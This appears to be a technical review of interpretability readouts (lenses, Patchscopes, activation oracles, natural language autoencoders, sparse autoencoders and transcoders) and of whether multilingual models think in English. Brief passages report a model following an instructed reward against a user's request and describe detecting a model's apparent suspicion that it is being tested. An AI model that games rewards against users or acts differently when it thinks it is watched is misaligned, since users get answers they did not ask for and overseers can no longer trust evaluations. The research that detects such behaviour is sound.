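The logit lens is one way to assign a language to a state, and other methods give different answers. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applies three methods to the same hidden states of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a method that does not use the vocabulary. For each layer, this third method represents the states from texts in each language as a cloud of points (one component of a Gaussian mixture) and checks which cloud a new state fits best.

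The prompts were exam questions in ten languages other than English. In the second half of the layers, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the tuned lens and the clouds did, and both of those leaned towards the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the clouds was especially clear in Llama 3.1, where the logit lens still showed a lot of English between 50% and 75% of the way through the model.

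Both alternatives have biases of their own. The tuned lens tends to show the output language early, as Wendler and colleagues feared. The clouds come from states labelled by the language of the input text, so they are well suited to detecting the prompt's language, regardless of how the model uses it. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for judging the methods. They also say that their numbers may change with choices such as the corpus used to fit the tuned lens, though they expect the overall trends to hold.

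In Aya-23, the clouds themselves showed a marked but temporary rise in English as the states passed through the layers, a result that is hard to attribute to the output matrix. In Apertus, a Swiss model trained on many languages, the states that looked foreign to the prompt's language almost always resembled languages other than English. This fits the earlier evidence that some models do lean toward English, depending on their training data, though the logit lens exaggerates the lean compared with the other methods.

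### When the corpus matters less

Some results that use a fitted lens depend little on the fitting corpus. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's state for a fact moves when the question is reworded, reformatted or translated. They passed the states through the Jacobian lens's matrix before comparing them. Changing the fitting corpus barely changed the order of the scores (rank correlations of 0.964 to 0.990).

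This doesn't conflict with the London example, because Shi and colleagues never turn the states into tokens. They compare distances between states that all passed through the same matrix. A different matrix can move "London" below 伦敦 and still keep the distance between the states for London and Paris about the same relative to other pairs.

A narrower check on the tuned lens was also reassuring. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained a new tuned lens for Pythia on 100 million tokens of C4. The new lens's layer-by-layer profiles correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with those from the lens that Pythia's developers provide. Both lenses were trained on mostly English text, so the comparison shows that one English corpus can stand in for another, but it provides little evidence about how a lens trained on Chinese text would behave.

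The danger is therefore greatest when the conclusion is about the name or language of the top token, and readers then need to know what text the lens was fitted on. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the Italian model Minerva-7B, reports that its Jacobian lens was fitted on 100 passages of Italian Wikipedia, and gives the download date and the random seed used to sample them. It also repeats its whole procedure with the logit lens. A second Jacobian lens, fitted on English, would show which of Minerva's Italian readouts depend on the Italian passages.

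## What changes when a model describes its own state in sentences?

A lens returns a ranking of single tokens, whatever text it was fitted on. Patchscopes use a language model to generate a description of the state, which can use a phrase or a whole sentence. This description also depends on the wording of the prompt and the tendencies of the model that generates it.

### Inserting a state into another prompt

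In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run a model on a source prompt and save the hidden state at one layer and position. They then run the same model, or another one, on a target prompt that contains a placeholder such as "x", and replace the placeholder's state at a chosen layer with the saved one. The model continues through its remaining layers and generates text as usual.

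Inserting the saved state at the last layer gives the logit lens, a special case in which the model only normalizes the state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, so the target prompt has no effect on the result. Applying a learned map to the state first gives the tuned lens. Inserting the state earlier makes the model run the layers that a lens skips, but on the target prompt instead of the source prompt.

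One kind of target prompt, the identity prompt, encourages the model to repeat whatever the saved state represents. To read the state at the word "CEO", for example, the prompt might be "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; x", with the saved state in place of x. In four models, identity prompts matched the model's own next-token prediction better than the logit lens or a regression-based tuned lens from layer 10 onwards. Some of this advantage may come from extra computation, since the identity prompt uses all the layers after the insertion and the lenses use none. As a result, a word read from a layer-12 state may not be computed until layer 20.

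### From Wales to Diana

A description prompt asks for more than one token. It gives three names, each followed by a short description, and ends with x. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, on the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and saved the state at the last token from several layers. With these states in place of x, the model generated these descriptions (shortened here):

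| Layer | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997), first wife of Prince Charles |

The first descriptions fit the word "Wales" alone. By layer 5, the description includes "Princess", which must come from the state because the target prompt never mentions it. The evidence that the state includes "Diana" is weaker, since the model might produce the most famous Princess of Wales from a state that contains only the title. The logit lens couldn't show any of this, because it rarely gives meaningful results in early layers and has no single token for the name. The oracle lens and Concept Lens can also return whole phrases, but they score each phrase's vector against the state, whereas a Patchscope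 generates text.

The state only has to identify Diana, because the remaining layers can supply the dates and the marriage from what the model learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the information can be decoded from the state with the help of those layers.

Across 400 names, the descriptions became more like Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then slowly less so. The decline may come from the method, because if the state goes in at a later layer, the earlier layers have already processed the letter "x", and the model can still draw on the states they produced as it writes.

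### Whose knowledge is it?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether describing a state reveals anything that the source text doesn't. They group Patchscopes with SelfIE, another 2024 method that inserts a state into a prompt asking for an interpretation, and they also tested a model trained to answer questions about hidden states. The questions asked for facts about something in the source text, such as a country's currency. For comparison, the same models answered from the text alone.

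| Model | Patchscopes | Trained describer | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Neither method was more accurate on average than using the text alone, even though Patchscopes was counted as correct if the answer appeared with any insertion layer. Correct answers to these questions also can't show that a describer read them from the first model's state, because a describer that recovers "United States" from that state can supply "dollar" itself.

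Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the source text from Llama's states. On most types of question, answering from the reconstructed text was about as accurate as using the trained describer (0.82 and 0.79 for currencies). They also found that when the describer knew facts that the model it was describing didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge. Using a more capable model to describe a weaker one, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues recommend for richer descriptions, could make this problem worse.

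### Purple broccoli

The describing model's learned associations can also override what the state contains. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, gave models source prompts such as "Here is a purple broccoli" and saved the states at the noun. They inserted these states into "The color of x is green or purple?" and counted how often the answer was purple, averaging over both orders of the two colours.

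The study compared nouns for which the model strongly preferred a familiar colour with nouns for which it had no clear preference. Answers about nouns with a strong preference were on average 18.84% less faithful to the source prompt, with drops ranging from 11.84% to 28.47% across four models. In Llama 3.2 1B, a preference was more likely when the noun appeared much more often with one colour than the other in a sample of text resembling its training data.

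Changing the form of the question also had a large effect. The second column below is for a prompt that gives several examples and then asks the model to complete "the color of x is". The third is for the two-option question with a correction that Gong, Yang and colleagues call BALOR. All figures are for nouns with a strongly preferred colour.

| Model | Two options | Open completion | Two options, corrected |
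|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1% | 5.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1% | 14.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.4% | 11.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2% | 18.4% | 73.5% |

Without the correction, every model scored below chance on the two-option question. Lower scores are expected on open completion because it allows more possible answers. But a researcher who used only the open-completion prompt would conclude that the states contained much less information about colour.

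The correction subtracts what the model would have answered without the state. It uses a second prompt with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of x:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with the state − α × score without it.

Suppose the state gives "green" 3.0 and "purple" 2.5, and the ordinary word gives them 4.0 and 1.0. With α = 1, the corrected scores are 2.0 for "green" and 4.0 for "purple", so the answer changes from "green" to "purple". The correction also raised scores on the other three topics, gender, culture and age, for almost every model.

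However, the right answer in these tests is always the less familiar one, so any method that penalizes the familiar answer tends to do well. Suppose a state from "green broccoli" scores "green" at 3.2 and "purple" at 2.0, so "green" leads by 1.2, compared with a lead of 3.0 for the ordinary word. The corrected scores are 2.4 for "green" and 3.0 for "purple", and the method wrongly reports purple. Including green broccoli in the tests would show how often this happens.

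### Training a model to answer questions about states

A model that has never seen a hidden state in place of a word may describe it badly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, therefore trained copies of models to answer questions about inserted states. They used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after a passage. They add each state v to the placeholder's own state h after scaling it to the same length:

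new state = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

Researchers tested whether an oracle can report something that is in neither the text nor its own training by teaching other copies of the models facts about 100 fictional people. They then gave these copies only a person's name and asked the oracle about, for example, the person's favourite food. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained Patchscopes, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The accuracy is low, but this is much better evidence that an oracle reads the state than a correct answer about a country's currency.

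In 21% of cases, the oracles also found a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never state, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and give no indication when an answer is uncertain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, and gives this as a reason for changing the training data.

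The question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

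### Descriptions that have to rebuild the state

Natural language autoencoders avoid this cue because nobody asks them a specific question. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description z of a state h. A second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a state R(z). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimize the average of

‖h − R(z)‖².

This objective doesn't require readable text, so they first train both models on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. Later training penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from this starting point. The finished autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the states.

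The descriptions are in English because the summaries and the verbalizer's instructions are. We can infer little about the state from this, since translating the descriptions into French reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly. A description's content can still include information about language. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

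Many details in these descriptions are invented. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. For a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, an autoencoder that the researchers trained themselves produced the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two look like scrambled pieces of the right surname.

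A claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the model's state, which may contain thoughts that aren't in the text. But that explanation is hard to apply to invented names. The descriptions were also informative, since a model given only a description could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Training for better reconstruction doesn't reliably reduce false or unsupported claims in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat on Claude, while Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased on three open models. Lek and colleagues reduced the increase by rewarding descriptions that narrow down the whole range of possible states, rather than descriptions that only help predict one.

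A natural language autoencoder can score well on reconstruction even when most of its claims are false. In one experiment, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced Claude's initial summaries with deliberately false ones. Although 99.3% of the resulting autoencoder's claims were implausible given the text, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the ordinary version. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each summary about the last token reached 67%. A good reconstruction score may therefore mostly reflect the last token.

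### Checking a description

Researchers can check claims about the source text by comparing the description with the text. In Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details were. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tends to worsen reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this difference too noisy to judge individual claims.

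Claims about what a model believes need to be tested by changing its state. In one test, Claude's instructions rewarded even numbers, and it gave even numbers although the user asked for odd ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Claude's state, converted both versions into states, and added the difference between them to Claude's state. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random change. This is good evidence that the description captured information about the reward that Claude was using.

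The evidence is less clear for descriptions suggesting that Claude suspects it is being tested. These descriptions became less common when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. The result supports a link between the descriptions and test-like prompts, but it doesn't show that the model believes it is in a test.

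A model can still learn more from descriptions of its states than from the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's age or native language, or the period of a book. It answered more accurately from descriptions of its states than from the text for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The verbalizer may have done some of the inference, but copying the text wouldn't have improved accuracy.

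Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, which made descriptions more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they did it only for the last 50 steps. Longer training on reconstruction alone made descriptions less useful for identifying a book's period, even as reconstruction improved.

### Would the answer change in another language?

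The language of a target prompt could affect a readout much as a lens's fitting corpus does. In the earlier flower example, the state (3, 0) contains a concept but no language, and the rows for "flower" and 花 are (1.0, −1.0) and (0.8, 1.0). If an English prompt makes the remaining layers add (0, −1), "flower" scores 4.0 and 花 scores 1.4. If a Chinese prompt makes them add (0, 1), 花 scores 3.4 and "flower" scores 2.0.

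No published test seems to put the same state into prompts that differ only in language. The Patchscopes check by Dumas and colleagues inserted states from German-to-Italian prompts into a single identity prompt, with examples such as "king" and "hello", so it didn't vary the language of the prompt that received the state. An identity prompt also asks only for repetition, so it may influence the output language less than a request for a description would.

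*Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) inserts saved states into translation prompts that name an input and an output language, and reports how often the inserted concept appears in the answer. Comparing language pairs isolates the effect of the prompt only if the saved state stays the same. The tokenizer may also affect the results. Rates were low for English to Bengali, where a ten-token limit cut off many answers.

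A direct test would save states from prompts in several languages and insert each one into English, Chinese and Bengali versions of the same description prompt. It would score the concept and the language of each answer separately, and allow enough tokens for a full answer in every language. It would also need a control with the ordinary word in place of the state, because a model may write better descriptions in English. If English prompts recovered the concept better, and their advantage was larger with the states than with the words, that would be some evidence that the states themselves are closer to English. If changing the prompt's language changed only the language of the answers, that difference would reflect the prompt.

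## Do sparse features escape the vocabulary?

A lens can return only vocabulary entries, and a Patchscope's output depends on the wording of its prompt. Sparse features seem to avoid both problems, because the network that finds them learns directions from the hidden states alone. Words are needed only to describe what a direction means.

### Directions without a token list

The Sparse Readout Prism described earlier trains a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding matrix, but researchers more often train one on hidden states. In the form given by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it turns a state h into a list of feature activations z and then rebuilds the state from them:

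z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each feature has one column in W_dec, which is its direction, and its entry in z determines how much of that direction goes into the rebuilt state ĥ. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z),

where the penalty discourages activity. One common version penalizes the sum of the activations. Another, called TopK, keeps only the k largest and needs no penalty. In their main experiment on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 features with k set to 64.

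Transcoders use the same idea to imitate a step of the model's computation. Each layer contains an MLP, a block that processes every token position separately. A cross-layer transcoder computes features from the input to each MLP and uses the features from that layer and all earlier ones to predict the MLP's output:

predicted output at layer m = Σ (over layers ℓ ≤ m) W_dec(ℓ→m) z_ℓ + b_m.

Researchers can then trace which features activate which others on a given prompt, and which ones raise the score of the answer. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.

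Neither objective refers to tokens, but the sparsity constraint affects whether two languages seem to share a concept. In the earlier flower example, a state's first number stands for the concept and its second for the language. Suppose the word "flower" produces the state (3, −1), and 花 produces (3, 1). One dictionary of features has directions for the concept (1, 0), for English (0, −1) and for Chinese (0, 1), so the state for 花 is three parts flower and one part Chinese. Another dictionary has a direction for the English word, (0.95, −0.32), and one for the Chinese word, (0.95, 0.32), so the same state is 3.16 parts of the Chinese word.

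Both dictionaries rebuild both states, apart from rounding. The first has a flower feature that is active in both languages, and the second has no shared features. The second is sparser, with one active feature instead of two, but it needs a direction for every word in every language. For 1,000 concepts in five languages, it needs 5,000 directions, while the first needs 1,005. A small dictionary therefore favours shared features, while a strict limit on how many features can be active at once favours separate ones.

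### Two ways to name a feature

A feature comes out of training as a numbered direction. The usual way to name it is to collect the texts that activate it most and have a language model describe what they have in common. The alternative is to look at which tokens the feature promotes:

token scores = W_U norm(v),

where v is the feature's direction. This is the logit lens with a feature in place of a state, so everything that affects the lens's ranking affects the name too. In the earlier flower example, the readout rows were (1.0, −1.0) for "flower" and (0.8, 1.0) for 花. The shared feature (1, 0) scores "flower" at 1.0 and 花 at 0.8, so a researcher would give a language-neutral feature an English name.

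Naming a feature from the texts that activate it avoids the output matrix, but the name then depends on which texts are searched. If those texts are all in English, the flower feature gets an English name again, and nobody learns that it also responds to 花. The descriptions are also usually written in English.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used two tests to compare the two ways of naming features. For the input test, a language model wrote some sentences that should activate the feature if its description was right, and others that shouldn't. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model under study wrote text, did the same with two random features, and had another language model pick the text that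 fitted the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test. For individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating texts passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for those based on promoted tokens. For features of Gemma 2 2B's hidden states, descriptions based on promoted tokens passed the output test 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for those based on activating texts. Combining the methods generally worked best.

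The two kinds of description can differ because a feature may respond to one thing and promote another. For example, one feature was active on sentences about competition in business and finance but promoted words about war. Only the two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions of 100 features by hand and found that 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In the rest, one description was more general than the other or covered a different aspect of the feature. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement among all features is probably lower.

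They note that names based on the tokens a feature promotes work less well in early layers, as one would expect of a logit lens, and can't express anything the vocabulary has no words for, such as a position in the text.

A convincing name is also weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the autoencoder's features could still predict well where those features were active.

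### How tokens and training text come back

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the model's state one token position at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that this objective favours surface-level features over broader meaning. In the first layers, a state holds little more than the identity of the current token, so a feature that detects that token is an efficient way to rebuild the state.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) tries to free the dictionary from this task by adding a lookup table with one vector per token:

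ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec + (vector for the current token).

The features then have to account only for what the token alone doesn't predict. This should leave more room for other features, but the table is still indexed by the tokenizer's vocabulary.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found more single-token features while studying "dead" ones, which no text in a large sample had activated. They wrote new prompts using the tokens each feature promoted or suppressed, and these activated 62% of the dead features they tested from the hidden states and 9.1% of those from the MLPs. In 73% of these cases, a start-of-text marker followed by one token was enough. So a feature can seem dead because the sample lacked the right token.

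The text used to train the dictionary also matters, as the fitting corpus does for a lens. A feature that helps only with Bengali barely reduces the error if the training text contains almost no Bengali. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent features specific to other languages weakly or not at all.

The amount of training text also changes which features appear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. The share of features with a close match in the 500-million-token dictionary was 2%, 17% and 29%, respectively, although the dictionaries trained on less text reconstructed the model's states almost as well. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a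 dictionary's features have stabilized.

Features can also split by writing system. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites evidence that writing a non-Latin-script language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of language-associated features. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that script matters more than linguistic structure. A feature labelled "Hindi" may therefore be closer to a feature for the Devanagari script than for the language.

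### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The best-known use of a transcoder on the question of English is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, and asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

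The attribution graphs for the three prompts had similar structures. Features for "small" and for antonyms led to features for largeness. Separately, features that detected the language, for example from an opening quotation mark in a French context, led to features that selected the language of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues grouped 27 features as multilingual, partly because the texts that activated them came from many languages. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to stay in all three graphs after the researchers removed minor features.

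The 20 out of 27 figure covers only features already chosen for being multilingual, so it doesn't mean that the languages share three quarters of all the features active on these prompts. The 10 out of 27 figure suggests that even shared features play different roles in different languages.

Interventions give stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. They applied the synonym features at six times their activation on the English prompt, which is unnaturally strong. The intervention began to work at about four times that activation in all three languages. Replacing features for "small" with features for "hot", also from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the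 language of the answer and left the rest of the task intact. This agrees with the patching experiments that moved concept and language separately.

English still had an advantage on the way to the output. The shared features for largeness often raised the scores of English words such as "large" directly, and more strongly than those of their translations. Other languages relied more on additional features that promote a specific word in a specific language. The English quotation-mark features had a weak and mixed direct effect on the features for saying "large", and worked mainly by suppressing features that would have suppressed the English word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features are "genuinely multilingual" but that English is the default output.

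These direct effects could produce the familiar lens readout, English first and then Chinese, even if the model never selects an English word. A logit lens at a middle layer adds up the direct effects of everything in the state, so "large" will rank above 大 until the features for Chinese output have taken effect.

A feature's direct effect on "large" depends on the output matrix's row for "large", including the row's length, so part of the English advantage may come from longer rows. That advantage would still be real, since the model uses those rows to choose its answer. The suppression among features is better evidence of an English default inside the model, because it doesn't pass through the output rows.

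Lindsey and colleagues chose these prompts because the method worked on them. They say attribution graphs give them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graphs also treat attention as fixed, but the step from "antonym" to "large" seems to work partly by changing attention.

### More sharing in larger models?

To see how general the sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they computed

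overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version,

and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. If an English paragraph activates 100 features, its translation activates 100, and 50 of them are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%.

Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, whose languages don't share a script.

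A feature that is active in several languages may not represent a meaning they share. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features that were most consistently active across six languages just before a model gave its answer. Many responded to full stops and colons at the point where reasoning ends and the answer begins. Comparing translations with unrelated paragraphs controls for ordinary punctuation, but not for names and numbers that a translation keeps. Dictionary size could also affect the comparison between models, because a larger dictionary has more room for separate features.

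The trend seems to contradict Lim, Aji and Cohn, who used the logit lens and concluded that larger models move into separate subspaces for each language. Both findings can be true if, as suggested earlier, larger models work out the answer in a shared space but prepare sooner to copy it from the options in the question. The studies also used different models. Running both measurements on the same models and prompts would show whether the findings conflict.

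### Changing how much English a model sees

Claude's training mix is fixed, so the experiment on Haiku can't show whether sharing depends on English. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. Four used the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. Their training text was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A fifth model was trained on only those four languages. The tokenizer used by all the models and the transcoders were both trained on equal amounts of text from each of the five languages.

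For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues counted the text sequences in each language that activated it and turned the counts into shares p. The multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = −Σ p log p / log 5.

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between English and French scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five languages scores 1.

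In all four mixes, the average score was fairly low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. Features that respond to several languages can therefore develop without English. This result doesn't show that a model trained on 90% English uses its shared features in a neutral way, and a high score can reflect shared punctuation as well as shared meaning. Smaller models with four layers didn't show the pattern.

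Harrasse and colleagues report that features specific to other languages overlapped with English-specific ones by 77% in the model with the least English and 84% in the one with the most. But they define a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, so the overlap should be close to zero. The figures must be based on some other definition, and until it is clear, they are poor evidence that more English makes other languages' features more like English ones.

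A few features in the last layers were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Turning off one language's features and adding another's made the right word in the new language rank much higher, though ranking it first usually took further adjustments. The dominant language had fewer such features than the others, which fits the idea that the model needs no special signal for its default language.

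*LangFIR* (2026) found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, with typically fewer than five language-specific features per language and the fewest for English. By itself, that result could come from the dictionary. If an autoencoder is trained almost entirely on English text, the constant b_dec can supply whatever English states have in common, so no feature needs to represent it. Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders on equal amounts of each language, so this explanation fits their result less well, which makes it better evidence that the default belongs to the model.

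Tokenization still affected the features, even though the tokenizer was balanced. The tokenizer used 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word, and its Arabic tokens rarely matched meaningful parts of words. Much of the capacity of features up to layer 3 went to reassembling Arabic words. Languages whose words were split more had weaker connections from their tokens to the features needed for the answer (correlation −0.82). A sparse feature doesn't have to be labeled with a token, but what it can respond to at each position still depends on how the tokenizer split the text.

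### Another seed, other features

If the features were the model's own units, dictionaries trained from different random starting points should contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other and counted it as shared if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

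Only 42% of features were shared between runs in Pythia 160M, and 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the model's states, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

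Gerasimov and colleagues found more stability with 96 dictionaries for GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures don't contradict those of Paulo and Belrose, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

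Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases. So features tied to the spelling of tokens are more likely to change with the seed.

Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, together they covered nearly the same part of the space in each run. Similarly, the two flower dictionaries cover the same plane, but one divides it into concept and language and the other into an English word and a Chinese word. If two seeds produced these dictionaries from the same model and text, a researcher using the first would report a shared concept, while a researcher using the second would report separate words.

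How sparsity is enforced also matters. In the GPT-2 comparison, autoencoders that penalize the sum of activations had up to 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but they rebuilt the states less accurately than TopK. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) varied k for Pythia 70M and compared three seeds. The stable share of the dictionary was 64% with 64 active features and 3% with 256, partly because most features were hardly ever active at the higher setting. That model's states have only 512 numbers, so allowing 256 active features probably rules out few possible descriptions.

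Researchers don't need to train many dictionaries to estimate which features will recur. Lim, Dasari and colleagues predicted stability from six measurements on a single run, and gave a stable feature a higher score than an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers expected.

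For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count of 20 shared features out of 27 comes from one transcoder, and another seed or a larger dictionary could change it. The interventions depend less on the exact features, because a direction taken from an English prompt changed the answers in French and Chinese regardless of how the dictionary divided the space around it. Repeating the count and the interventions with a second transcoder would show how much of the overlap comes from the model rather than the transcoder.

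## If a readout shows nothing, is the information missing?

When a word appears in a readout, researchers can change the state along that word's direction and see whether the model's answer changes. A word's absence is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the concept or may represent it in a form that the readout can't show.

If we add a third number to each state in the toy vocabulary example, the readout rows could be (1.2, 0.2, 0) for "big" and (1.0, 0.5, 0) for 大. The states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) would then get identical scores, even though later layers may use the third number. A real model has far more rows than dimensions, so probably few directions have no effect on any score. But many may change the scores too little to alter the top-ranked tokens. Wendler and colleagues found that much of Llama-2's middle-layer state lay in such directions.

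### Image patches and words in context

When Saini and colleagues applied the logit lens to image patches, they got mostly commas and articles. They improved the readout by removing a component that text vectors share. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) keeps the patch vectors unchanged and compares them with the model's hidden states for words in sentences. The vector for a patch that shows a tower may not resemble the readout row or the input embedding for "tower", but it may still resemble the model's hidden state at "tower" in a sentence about one.

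LatentLens first runs the language model on about three million short image captions and stores hidden states from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry. It then computes the cosine similarity between a patch's state and every stored state, across all eight layers. The five most similar stored states supply the description, each as a word in its caption, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". Because the caption is known, the method can rejoin a word that the tokenizer split, such as "belfry" from "b", "elf" and "ry". The description is therefore limited by the captions rather than the vocabulary.

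Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models that process both images and text. On average across models and layers, LatentLens made 68% of patches interpretable, compared with 32% for the nearest input vectors and 24% for the logit lens. They built nine of the models by joining each of three language models to each of three image encoders and training only the small network in between. The table gives the share of interpretable patches in these nine.

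| Language model | Input vectors | Logit lens, early layers | Logit lens, late layers | LatentLens, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 34–62% | Below 25% | 60–80% | Mostly 60–85%, about 53% at the last layer for some |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–50% | Below 25% | Much higher with one encoder of three | Mostly 60–85% |
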